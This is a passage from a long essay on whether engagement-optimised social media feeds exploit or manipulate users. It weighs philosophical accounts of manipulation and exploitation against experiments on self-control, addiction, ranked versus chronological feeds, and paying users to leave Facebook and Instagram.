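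The clip does badly because of why it came first, not because of what it contains. If the same clip would have topped Maya's feed at noon, the platform has not used her tiredness, and she has just stayed up late with something funny. A defender could add that some people are awake at that hour because they work nights or can't sleep, and are glad of the company. So the critic needs to show that the system ranks clips differently for Maya because she is tired. This could happen without anyone at the platform asking for it, since a model that receives the time of day and her viewing history could find the pattern without containing anything labelled "tired".

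A ranking formula also need not distinguish the dumplings from the clip that Maya was too tired to turn off. At X's August rate of 0.004 points per predicted second, sixty predicted seconds of watching either post would add 0.24 to its score. Other parts of the formula might separate the two, for instance if she often tapped "not interested" late at night, but people who can't bring themselves to stop watching may not tap it.

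The famine appeal is the hardest of the three. Graff discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Noggle, in which one person describes starving children vividly so that another will give their suffering its proper weight. The vividness is not itself a reason to donate, but it helps the listener appreciate one that already exists, and Noggle does not think it has to be manipulative. Graff then changes the case so that the listener has decided, after long thought, to give a limited sum to environmental protection, and the speaker knows this but describes the children anyway. That seems worse, even though the children's need is the same.

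Maya is in the same position as Graff's listener, except that the platform does not know what she has decided. Graff thinks this ignorance excuses the platform less than one might expect. A friend can choose to play on someone's feelings only when something important is at stake, but a system that maximises clicks will use any passing mood that increases clicks, so the company can foresee that the system will often pull people away from their plans. Graff also cites a leaked Facebook document from 2017, which said the company could tell when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". Facebook denied using this to target adverts, so the document is evidence only of what the company could do.

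If the platform shows Maya the appeal at breakfast because she gives to charity, it is persuading her. If it shows her the appeal just after a run of sad videos, because people in that mood donate more, it is using her mood, and an honest explanation of why she saw the appeal would be uncomfortable to read. Even then, it would be odd to say the platform had exploited her if she was later glad to have given £30 to famine relief. "Exploited" would fit better if she regretted the donation because she had meant the money for conservation.

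The four tests therefore don't have equal weight. Using a weakness for gain is part of what exploitation means, whereas disclosure and endorsement are mainly evidence of whether a weakness was used. The defence of feeds is right about the dumplings and, in most versions, about the charity. It is wrong about the clip if the system chose it because Maya was tired. How well the defence holds overall depends on how much of a typical feed resembles the clip.

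### Exploitation without manipulation, and the reverse

Exploitation and manipulation can each occur without the other, though critics often use the words interchangeably. The traveller in the desert exploits the hiker without bypassing the hiker's judgement, since the hiker reasons well and correctly decides to pay.

A platform could do the same. Suppose parents of children with a rare disease have spent ten years building a support group on one service, and the group's records can't be moved elsewhere. The company knows the parents have nowhere else to go, so it announces that it will put an advert after every post in the group. The parents read the announcement, dislike it and stay. If the terms are unfair, the company is exploiting them, even though it has hidden nothing from them and they have made no mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers count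 pressure short of coercion as manipulation. They might call this case manipulative too, but only because the company took advantage of the parents' lack of alternatives, which is also what made it seem exploitative.

Suppose a charity runs a free video service without adverts. Its staff notice that many people watch until three in the morning, so they secretly make clips load slowly after midnight, and tired viewers get bored and go to bed. This is manipulation on most accounts, since it uses people's impatience to change their behaviour without their knowledge. It isn't exploitation, because the charity gains nothing and the viewers get more sleep. Whether the charity acts wrongly is debatable, and those who think it does will probably object that it didn't get the viewers' consent.

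A defender of feeds therefore cannot rule out exploitation by showing that feeds do not manipulate anyone. Proving that a feed is manipulative would not settle the question either. Philosophers who object to feeds disagree about what the manipulation consists of, and some can make their case without mentioning exploitation.

### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They count an influence as covert if the person is not aware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. People can manipulate others by lying, but also by playing on their desires or presenting true facts in a slanted order.

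Secrecy is required because people can take account of influences they know about. A shopper who knows that the salesman earns a commission can discount his enthusiasm. People who later discover a hidden influence realise that they did not understand their own motives, and they feel played. Susser and colleagues think digital services are especially well suited to hidden influence, because they record when each person is easiest to sway and can change what that person sees in response.

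The 1 a.m. clip seems to fit. Maya knows that the app is trying to keep her watching, but not that it has learned when she is least able to resist. She couldn't easily find this out, because she sees only her own feed and has no daytime version to compare it with. The definition also requires the influence to be intentional, which is harder to say of a pattern that no employee chose.

Much ordinary manipulation is obvious, which is a difficulty for the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips. A parent whose teenager nags for a new phone knows what the teenager wants and how they are trying to get it. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who tempt others openly have usually tried to hide their strategy and failed. That may be true of some seducers, but the nagging teenager has not tried to hide anything.

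The same difficulty arises for feeds. Suppose the app printed a notice above the clip saying "you tend to keep watching when you are tired". The influence would no longer be hidden, so on this theory it would no longer be manipulation. But the notice wouldn't make Maya less tired. She might read it, agree and still watch the next clip. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the philosopher Michael Cholbi's suggestion that manipulators can succeed by wearing down people's resistance to temptation, so that they form intentions at odds with their considered values. This can happen even when the influence is disclosed.

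For other philosophers, only the manipulator's intentions need to be hidden, so what technology companies say publicly about their aims matters. Clegg wrote that the goal of Facebook's ranking was to show people what they found most meaningful, and "not to keep you glued to your smartphone for hours on end". If that was true, Facebook's aim was not hidden, but if it was false, users who believed it had less reason to be on guard, even if Facebook had published every detail of the ranking formula.

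Susser and colleagues use the word "exploiting" in their definition, but they mean only that the manipulator makes use of a weakness, as the charity that slows down its videos also does. Calling the 1 a.m. clip exploitation in the full sense adds that the platform profits from Maya's weakness and wrongs her by doing so. The difference matters in practice because a notice might deal with the secrecy while the platform still profits from her weakness.

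### Manipulation in plain sight

Benn and Lazar think manipulation need not be hidden. In their view, someone manipulates a person if they undermine that person's decision-making power in order to change their behaviour, for example by preying on their emotions, momentary whims or mental shortcuts. By decision-making power they mean roughly the ability to choose among one's options in a way that advances one's goals. Casinos manipulate gamblers into staying longer by having no visible clocks, which relies on concealment, but many human weaknesses can be exploited just as well when people know about them. Michael Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, likewise holds that manipulation is always careless but only sometimes hidden.

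Adding the notice to Maya's clip would change little on Benn and Lazar's account. Her goal is to be awake at work, and the clip makes her worse at pursuing it whether or not she knows why she is watching. Benn and Lazar think manipulation wrongs people by taking control of their will and by treating them as subordinates whose will others may use. The second wrong is close to Allen Wood's idea that using someone's weakness degrades them.

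Benn and Lazar nonetheless share some of the defenders' doubts. They think most people have only a mild complaint about online manipulation, because attempts usually fail and the stakes tend to be low when they succeed. They find it hard to get very upset about people who spend a little too much money or look at a screen for longer than they think they should. They worry more about what they call stochastic manipulation, in which each attempt has little chance of influencing any one person but many attempts together change how a population behaves.

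Suppose that a clip has a 2 per cent chance of keeping a tired viewer up for another half an hour, and that a platform shows it to 10 million tired viewers. (These figures are invented.) About 200,000 of them will stay up and lose 100,000 hours of sleep in total, although each viewer was very unlikely to be affected. Benn and Lazar argue that even these 200,000 have a weaker complaint than they would have if the clip had been certain to work. An attempt that fails by luck is nearly as wrong as one that succeeds by luck. If a lucky success were as wrong as a certain one, it would follow that the 9.8 million viewers who put the phone down have almost as serious a complaint as someone whom the platform was sure to manipulate, which is hard to believe.

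This argument seems better suited to adverts than to feeds. Someone may see a particular advert a few times, but Maya's feed tries again with every post. If each of 30 clips had an independent 2 per cent chance of keeping her up, the chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45, or 45 per cent.

Benn and Lazar point out that repeated showings of the same advert are not independent, since a person who ignored it yesterday will probably ignore it today. But a recommender system can drop the kinds of clip that Maya ignores and show her more of the kinds that have kept her up before, so her chance of losing sleep may rise over time. She would then be complaining about months of lost sleep, which is harder to dismiss as trivial.

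Benn and Lazar think that the worst manipulation online comes from other users. People who lie and stir up prejudice tend to produce engaging posts, so systems that rank by engagement send them an audience. The idea of exploitation helps describe the platform's part in this. A platform that earns advertising money while a fraudster frightens someone into buying a fake cure may not have manipulated the victim itself. But it has profited from the victim's fear, and if it knew what was happening and left the ranking alone, it plausibly exploited the victim, as the fraudster did.

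### Treachery when the data is collected

According to both of these theories, the wrong occurs when a platform influences someone. *Machine Learning Manipulation as Treachery*, an article in the Journal of Applied Philosophy, argues that companies such as Facebook had already wronged users by the way they obtained their data. According to the article, these companies led users to believe that recommendation systems existed to personalise their experience, when the main purpose was to discover when users were vulnerable.

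The article calls this treachery, which it defines as deception meant to gain power over someone by co-opting their own agency. For example, a colleague might ask sympathetically about a coworker's worries and note the answers to use against them in the next round of promotions. The coworker volunteers the information out of trust. Maya similarly taught the system about her habits by liking, pausing and scrolling, believing this would get her better recipes.

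The article considers several similar but more familiar complaints, namely that the companies were insincere, that users never gave informed consent, that the companies hid their commercial motives, and that they now dominate their users. It argues that none of these captures the central wrong. It also holds that treachery is wrong even if the traitor never uses the power. The wrong is pro tanto, which means it always counts against an action but other considerations could outweigh it. If this is right, the company wronged Maya long before the night of the clip, and would have wronged her even if it had only ever shown her dumplings.

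A critic who makes this argument doesn't have to prove that the clip kept Maya awake, or that she would have gone to bed without it, which would be difficult to show. The argument can also hold even if people enjoy their feeds, because a person can enjoy the company of someone who is deceiving them.

But the argument does need evidence that discovering vulnerabilities was the main purpose of collecting the data, which is a strong claim. A system can infer from the same record both that Maya likes dough and when she can't stop. A company that only wanted to predict her responses would collect all of it and might never separate her weaknesses from her tastes. It would have acquired power over her, but it may not have deceived her about why it wanted the data. The claim is easier to defend where a company studied its users' low moods and told them only about personalisation.

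The charge also depends on what users believe, which changes over time. Someone who joined Facebook in 2008 may well have thought it wanted to know their interests for their own benefit, while someone who joins a video app today has probably heard that it will try to keep them watching. Silence about the business model would not be enough to deceive the newer user, although few people can guess how much an app can learn from a pause in scrolling at 1 a.m.

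Bhargava and Velasquez's argument from insult holds that platforms demean users by getting them to contribute to their own addiction. It resembles the treachery argument, but it requires the addiction to be harmful. Treachery requires no harm and, unlike exploitation, no gain. A company that gathered a million people's data under false pretences and went bankrupt before using it would have betrayed them without exploiting them. If a competitor then bought the data and used it to find the hour when each person was least able to stop watching, it would be exploiting people it had never deceived.

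## Whether feeds give people what they want or use their weak self-control

Much of the disagreement about feeds is over whether an ordinary evening's scrolling is more like Maya's dumpling video or the clip that kept her up at 1 a.m. Both count as engagement. A platform that maximises watching serves people if they keep watching because they want to, as a restaurant does when it cooks more of the dishes that sell. But if they keep watching because they find it hard to stop, the platform is making money from their weak self-control.

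The argument that platforms use people's vulnerabilities depends on weak self-control being real and fairly common. So does the argument that users get an unfair deal, at least if unwanted time counts as part of what users give up. For structural critics, competition over engagement harms users mainly if the extra engagement is bad for them. Defenders rely on engagement being reasonable evidence of what people want, an assumption that economists call revealed preference. The obvious alternative is to ask people what they want. Researchers call the answers stated preferences and hope they come closer to people's reflective preferences.

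### Two selves sharing one user

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a platform that wrongly infers what its users want from what they consume. It introduces the model with the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats most of a bowl of crisps. The host concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl, but the guest is hoping that somebody will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been kind.

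In the model, each user has a reflective self and an impulsive self, and views items one at a time. While the reflective self is still interested, it gets an average value of v from each item. W is what the user could have gained by spending that time on something else. After each item, the reflective self is still interested with probability q. With probability p, the item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

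A visit therefore has two parts. It lasts an average of 1/(1 − q) items until the reflective self has had enough, and each of these brings a net gain of v − W. Impulse then carries the user through an average of p/(1 − p) more items, which are worth nothing to the reflective self and cost W each in lost time. Adding the two parts gives:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

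A higher p increases the number of items viewed and reduces the benefit. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8.

| Chance that impulse takes over (p) | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 6 | 4 |
| 75% | 8 | 2 |
| 83% | 10 | 0 |

An engineer who could see only the middle column would think the product was getting better, and might be right. Visits could also grow from five items to eight because the platform found videos that held the reflective self's interest for longer. If q rose to 0.875 while p stayed at zero, the user would view eight items and gain 8 instead of 2. The visit is equally long in both cases, so the engineer cannot tell from its length which change has occurred.

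If p rises above five-sixths, the user can expect to lose by opening the app, so they stop, and engagement falls from ten items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this with people who publicly delete their accounts, often after being among the heaviest users. Just below five-sixths, engagement is at its maximum but the user gains nothing from the service, whereas the hiker in the desert gained a great deal by paying $1,000 to save his life.

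Moreishness is not always bad, however, because content that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable on reflection. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. At a p of 50 per cent, the user views six items and gains 6, more than the 5 they would gain from content with no moreishness. At 75 per cent, the user views eight items but the gain falls back to 5. A platform that increased engagement would therefore help its users up to a point and harm them beyond it, and it could not identify that point from its engagement figures.

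A feed can exploit its users' weak self-control even if the platform isn't greedy. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. A defender therefore can't infer that a feed is good from the company's good intentions.

The model depends on two assumptions that a defender could question. One is that what the reflective self wants is what the user really wants. The other is that users correctly foresee how a visit will go. If they don't, the result is worse for them, because they can keep visiting at a loss. A user who thinks p is 75 per cent when it is 90 per cent expects to gain 2 but loses 4.

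### How much of their use people would rather do without

The best-known attempt to measure the problem is a 2020 experiment reported in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021). The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through adverts on Facebook and Instagram. The participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

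Some participants, chosen at random, could set a daily time limit for each app. When they reached it, the phone closed the app, and most of them could not override this immediately. Nobody paid them to set limits, yet those who had the option spent 22 minutes a day less on the six apps over twelve weeks, a fall of 16 per cent. At the end, 78 per cent of them still had limits that restricted their use. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. People who can stop on their own have no reason to pay for a lockout, so Allcott and colleagues take this as evidence of weak self-control.

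Another randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. As with other habits, using the apps less had made it easier to keep using them less.

Allcott and colleagues combine the two results to estimate that, without self-control problems, their participants would have spent 48 minutes a day less on the apps, or 31 per cent. This estimate, the study's most quoted figure, is larger than the 22 minutes that people saved by setting limits because weak self-control adds to today's use, which adds to tomorrow's through habit. The estimate depends on assumptions, such as how quickly habits fade, but most of the alternatives the researchers tried gave larger effects.

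The effect varied widely around this average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. At the start, about 42 per cent of participants said they wanted no change in their phone use, and about 40 per cent said they wanted to cut it by more than a fifth.

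Most participants seem to have understood their own habits fairly well. People in the control group underestimated their future use by only about 4 per cent. This counts against the idea that platforms hold people mainly by drawing them into more use than they expected.

The 31 per cent figure does not measure the effect of engagement-optimised ranking, because the six items on the list include web browsers, which have no feed of their own, and Snapchat, which many people use for messages. *Bonsai* (2025), a paper on feeds that users design for themselves, cites tests in which Meta made its feeds partly chronological in 2020. Time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram. Ranking evidently keeps people on these apps for longer, but the tests do not show whether they were glad of the extra time.

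The data are also old. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge in the brief that short videos have become much more popular since 2020, and they did not study TikTok. Their participants were volunteers, were 34 years old on average and took part early in the pandemic. The researchers also guided participants through setting limits, which probably led more of them to use the limits. But reweighting the sample to resemble American adults raised the estimate, so the figure is not obviously too high.

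Some newer research is consistent with the two-selves model. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of sessions that people regret, cites a finding by Reinecke and Hofmann that more than half of all social media sessions conflict with another important goal. Such a conflict isn't necessarily a failure of self-control, since a student may reasonably decide that ten minutes of videos matters more than ten minutes of revision. But people can also scroll without having decided anything. In *Seeing Your Mindless Face*, Kim and Kim (2026) had 84 people watch short videos in a laboratory on an app that periodically showed them their own face, their name or a black screen. The interruptions helped them stop of their own accord. In the model's terms, an interruption lets the reflective self decide, and a viewer who then chooses to leave was probably not staying by choice.

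### What people say about the posts they see

Critics also claim that ranking by engagement selects posts that people do not value. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this on 806 Twitter users in February 2023 (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

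People rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological political tweets. The ranked political tweets were much angrier, and the ranked tweets as a whole contained more hostility towards the other political side.

The overall result favours ranking, as its defenders can fairly point out. But the advantage over simply sorting tweets by time is very small for a system with so much information about each user. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent longer on the ranked feed, so the extra time came with only a slight increase in how much they wanted what they saw, and with political posts that they wanted less.

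These results can be consistent with a third of use being unwanted, because the two experiments measured different things. Milli and colleagues asked about the first ten tweets, when most people presumably still want to be reading. In the two-selves model, the loss comes later, after the reflective self wants to stop. Somebody can enjoy every video in an evening and still wish they had stopped an hour earlier. A critic who wants to show that a feed with good posts keeps people too long should ask them about the whole session as well as about single posts.

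Engagement and value do not always conflict either. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes an experiment that reordered people's feeds to reduce polarisation. If the platforms' own rankings already kept people on for as long as possible, any other order should have shortened their visits. That happened on Facebook and Reddit, but on X people stayed longer. X could apparently have had less divisive feeds and more engagement.

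### Why stated preferences can mislead too

If clicks are poor evidence of what people want, platforms could instead rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by choosing the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the twenty or so they had rated. The resulting feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards their opponents as Twitter's feed did, which suggests that many people dislike political abuse mainly when it is aimed at their own side.

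*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a study of 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants first had a minute to react to posts in a mock feed, then divided ten coins among similar posts according to what they would like in an ideal feed. They gave far more coins to reliable sources but did not react to them any more often. The feeds they later arranged by hand had more trustworthy sources at the top than a feed ranked by popularity, and about as wide a mix of political views.

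This is weak evidence against the worry about echo chambers. Kim and colleagues excluded the four people whose reactions matched their stated wishes, because they wanted to study people whose reactions and wishes differed. They also asked participants to arrange the feed for an imaginary person, such as a young conservative or an undecided 18-year-old, using a deliberately balanced set of 15 posts. People may choose for a stranger what they would not choose for themselves. The participants were describing what a good feed ought to contain, which is useful to know but not quite the same as what they want to look at.

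A person who resolves on Sunday to spend no more than ten minutes a day on Instagram may be forgetting how tired they will be on Thursday, and there is no general reason to trust the plan over the choice they make when tired. The limits experiment partly answers this objection. Participants could change their limits from one day to the next, and most were still restricting themselves after twelve weeks. A preference that lasts that long, and that people will pay to act on, deserves more weight than a survey answer.

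Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that researchers' usual justification for recommender systems is defective. According to that justification, a system estimates what people prefer, recommends accordingly, and so makes them better off. Khosrowi and Beck object that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and relies on economic theories that behavioural research has since undermined. They also doubt that recommender systems have genuine information about the preferences that matter to welfare.

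The usual story might be wrong in several ways. The party guest's choices did not match the guest's preferences. People can also prefer things that do them no good, as when someone badly wants a useless remedy because they believe it works. And a feed can make its own predictions come true. If a system predicts that a teenager will like videos about gambling and shows little else, the teenager may develop the interest, and the prediction will then appear correct in the system's records.

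Khosrowi and Beck leave open whether recommender systems can be justified, and propose research to give them a sounder justification. For now, their argument means that feeds can't be defended simply by pointing out that people watch them. It also creates a difficulty for some critics, since a feed built on stated preferences would also need a theory of why satisfying those preferences is good for people. But if users themselves object to how a platform keeps them watching, a critic who alleges exploitation can take up that complaint without a complete theory of welfare.

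### The dispute over addiction

Bhargava and Velasquez's argument that platforms exploit users depends on users being addicted, not just having weak self-control. How many users are addicted depends heavily on the definition. Allcott and colleagues explain in their 2026 brief that economists call something addictive if using it now increases later use and people use more of it than they had planned. By that standard, their experiment is good evidence that many people are addicted to social media, at least mildly.

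Esther Rincón, a psychologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), lists three requirements for addiction: needing more to get the same effect, withdrawal, and negative consequences. She adds that neither of the main diagnostic manuals includes addiction to social media. The American manual does recognise gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction, so the idea of addiction without a drug is not itself controversial among psychiatrists.

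Without an agreed diagnosis, researchers rely on questionnaires. A common one, the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, has one question for each of Griffiths's six components of addiction. According to *Examining the relationship between problematic social media use and caffeine use disorder*, which uses the scale, it has no universally validated cut-off, so researchers choose their own. *Social media addiction in five major mental disorders* applies two cut-offs to the same people. In its control group of 162, a quarter counted as addicted when the cut-off was four of the six signs, but only 6 per cent did when it was all six. *Bullying, cyberbullying, and social network addiction among adolescents*, a study of Omani schools, places the top quarter of its own participants in a "high addiction" group, while warning that this is not a diagnosis. That rule would put about a quarter of students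 in the group at any school, even one where hardly anyone used social media.

The psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood offer the most direct challenge to claims of widespread addiction. They surveyed 380 American Instagram users, according to Nature Asia's press release *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025). Eighteen per cent agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only 2 per cent had symptoms suggesting a risk of addiction. The table compares these figures with others.

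| People studied | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,933 American adults, 2020 | At least one sign of moderate addiction to their phone, often or always | 84% |
| The same people | At least one sign of severe addiction to their phone, often or always | 41% |
| 162 people in a control group | Four of the six signs on the Bergen scale | 25% |
| The same people | All six signs | 6% |
| 380 American Instagram users | Feeling at least somewhat addicted | 18% |
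| The same people | Symptoms suggesting a risk of addiction | 2% |

Anderson and Wood suspect that the news media are partly responsible for the gap between how addicted people feel and how addicted they are. In three years of American news, they found 4,383 articles that mentioned "social media addiction" and 50 that mentioned "social media habit". In an experiment with 824 other Instagram users, those prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control of it and blamed both themselves and the platform more. If this is right, critics who tell people they are addicted may slightly worsen the problem, and users' complaints about platforms are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear, because people complain more when they think of their use as an addiction.

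The 2 per cent figure comes from a survey of people who were 44 years old on average, and Natalia Martín-María, another psychologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, thinks researchers should repeat the study with people aged 12 to 30. Rincón reports very serious cases in clinics, including children who are failing at school. Two per cent of the world's more than five billion social media users would be more than 100 million people, although the rate may not be the same everywhere.

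The clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi takes a similar view. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes her as saying that addiction may be the right word for a small number of people who can't stop despite serious damage to their lives, but the wrong word for the vast majority. She thinks using the term precisely makes it easier to hold platforms responsible, because calling average use an addiction shifts attention from how companies design their products to diagnosing individuals. Bhargava and Velasquez could accept this, but their argument would then apply fully to only a few per cent of adults and perhaps a larger share of teenagers.

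Some philosophers object that critics of the attention economy, including Bhargava and Velasquez, rely on poor cognitive science. These critics tend to describe addiction as a brain disease that replaces choice with compulsion. Others draw a sharp line between attention that a person directs and attention that something else captures, or treat self-control as a supply that runs down with use. Recent research suggests that a person's goals, what stands out on the screen and what has rewarded them in the past jointly guide attention. Someone who reaches for their phone at dinner without thinking may have formed that habit through many deliberate choices. On this view, choice and compulsion are usually both present, in varying proportions.

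The objection weakens any argument that users cannot stop, but it weakens the experiments less. Kleinberg and colleagues label the two selves in their model "system 1" and "system 2" but say they do not rely on the psychology behind those labels. The limits experiment requires only that people will pay to restrict what they do later, whatever the mechanism in the brain.

### Whether ordinary weakness is enough

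Anderson and Wood conclude that most heavy use is habit, but this does not clear the platforms of exploitation, because a company can also profit from a habit that people would like to break. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the average participant lost 48 minutes a day to weak self-control, which comes to nearly 300 hours, or about twelve full days, a year. A loss of that size is harder to dismiss as an assault on people's dignity than twenty minutes of unintended scrolling, even if no single evening did much harm.

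These users satisfy most of the definition of exploitation, since they have a weakness and the platform earns advertising money from it. The case also resembles the desert sale in structure. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $80 a year, and stress that people can overuse a product and still get a good deal of value from it. Such users are better off with the app than without it, but worse off than they would be with one they found easier to put down.

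The critic still has to show that the platform wrongs its users, and to explain what is special about feeds. When Allcott and colleagues asked people what they did too much or too little of, the answers for social media were close to those for exercise, saving for retirement and eating unhealthy food. Gyms, credit card companies and makers of crisps all profit from weak self-control. Some critics will readily say that these businesses exploit their customers too. Anyone who thinks that selling crisps is mostly innocent needs a further condition to show that feeds are exploitative.

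One difference is how precisely a platform can optimise what it offers. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to a host who can bioengineer crisps to maximise how many each guest eats. This precision makes a feed more likely to find a user's weakness, but it also helps the feed find things that are useful to them, such as good recipes.

The better condition comes from the distinction Allcott and colleagues draw in their brief between addictive features and merely engaging ones. If people could choose in advance, they would want an engaging feature and would allow themselves more time for it, but they would rather not have an addictive one, even though they use it when it is there. A company that keeps an addictive feature, knowing that its users would vote to remove it, is making money from them against their own judgement. That is a good candidate for disrespect in Wood's sense, even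 if none of the users is ill. Most platforms do offer time limits, but Allcott and colleagues note that few people use them, partly because companies leave them deep in settings menus. When the researchers put limits in front of people in the experiment, 89 per cent used them.

None of these experiments applied that test to ranking itself. A researcher could ask people on Sunday to choose their feed for the coming week, either one ranked for engagement or one that holds them for less time, and make the choice binding. If most chose the feed ranked for engagement, its defenders would have a much better argument than the fact that people watch it. The answers would probably vary from person to person, as overuse does. A platform has hardly any weakness to exploit in the fifth or so of participants who lost less than ten minutes a day. The complaint is far stronger for the 13 per cent who lost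 more than 100 minutes, although the same system may well rank both groups' posts with the same weights.

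## Whether users are worse off and whether they can leave

Someone who loses 48 minutes a day to weak self-control may still be better off with the app than without it. Theories differ on whether the platform could still be exploiting that person. Brown and Brooks's comparison with parasites applies only if users lose overall. Bhargava and Velasquez's argument requires only some harm, which an addictive feature could cause even to someone who benefits from the platform overall.

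Other versions of the charge, including Wood's objection to using a person's weakness and complaints about unfair terms, do not require users to be worse off. Proof that people benefit from social media would therefore refute the comparison with parasites but not the complaint about unfair terms.

Whether users are worse off also depends on the comparison. A user might be worse off than they would be if they quit alone, if nobody around them had the app, or if the app ranked its posts differently. Researchers have run experiments on all three comparisons, and the results do not agree.

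### Paying people to stay away

The most direct test is to pay some users to leave. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind, run with Meta before the 2020 American presidential election. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, but the company could not block the results. The participants were 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27 per cent of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for the first week only. The experiment therefore measures the effect of five further weeks away.

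At the end, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and the researchers combined the answers into an index. Leaving Facebook improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations and leaving Instagram by 0.041. Both effects are small. Leaving Facebook would move a user from the middle of the range to above about 2.4 per cent more users. By comparison, the average psychological treatment improved wellbeing by 0.27 standard deviations in a review of 419 trials that the researchers cite. The Instagram result is less certain than the Facebook one, because it did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance after they adjusted for testing 61 outcomes.

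Seven earlier experiments, each lasting at least a week, had found an average improvement of 0.11 standard deviations. Their estimates ranged from 0.02 to 0.47, and both extremes came from studies of about 150 people. Quitting seems to help, but probably by less than the earlier work suggested.

One reason the effect is so small is that people who left one app used others instead. Among participants who agreed to share their phone records, leaving Facebook cut time on Facebook by 37 minutes a day but total time on apps by only 9. Leaving Instagram cut time on Instagram by 20 minutes a day, with no significant fall in total time on apps. The experiment therefore mostly compares using Facebook or Instagram with using other apps, such as TikTok and YouTube. Bhargava and Velasquez think most of the harm comes from lost time. People who switch to other apps don't regain that time, so their mood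 might hardly change even if the loss is serious.

Participants also left while most of their friends stayed, so missing invitations or gossip could have offset some of the benefit of being away.

An average can also hide large effects on a few people. If, hypothetically, leaving Facebook improved the mood of one user in ten by 0.6 standard deviations and did nothing for the rest, the average improvement would still be 0.06. In the actual data, women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 standard deviations by leaving Instagram, and the estimates for men and for older women were less than half as large. On Facebook, people aged 35 and over gained more than younger ones. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, so the results are leads for further work more than firm findings.

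If addiction caused most of the harm, the heaviest users should benefit most from leaving. Participants with above-median use did not benefit significantly more than the others. But if only a few per cent of adults are addicted, nearly all above-median users are not addicted, so this comparison could miss a larger benefit among those who are.

Fewer than 1 per cent of the people whom Meta invited completed the experiment, and all of them had agreed to leave the platform for $25 a week. People who would find a week without Instagram very hard are probably missing from the sample, whether they love it or are hooked on it. On a typical day, 15 to 20 per cent of the group with the longer break used the platform, compared with about 90 per cent of the others. A modest payment is evidently enough to get many users to leave for a while, which counts against the idea that most of them are helpless.

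### What people ask for to give a platform up

Most people want a good deal of money to leave a platform, even if leaving makes them slightly happier. In an earlier experiment by Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, the median participant asked for $100 to leave Facebook for four weeks, although leaving improved people's reported wellbeing.

Economists often treat such payments as a measure of how much a product benefits its users. By that measure, $100 for four weeks implies a benefit of $1,300 a year, far more than the $280 in the earlier example of how a user and a platform might divide the surplus. The platform would then be keeping a very small share of the surplus.

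The payments and the mood scores could both be accurate. People may want things from Facebook that don't cheer them up, such as news of a friend's illness. Habit and weak self-control may also lead them to ask for more money to give it up than they would on reflection. Or the payment may partly reflect the disadvantage of being without Facebook while everybody else still has it, rather than the value of having it.

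### The collective trap

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, separated these two quantities in an experiment on American college students in the summer of 2023. Their main results come from 371 TikTok users and 336 non-users, and 235 Instagram users and 25 non-users.

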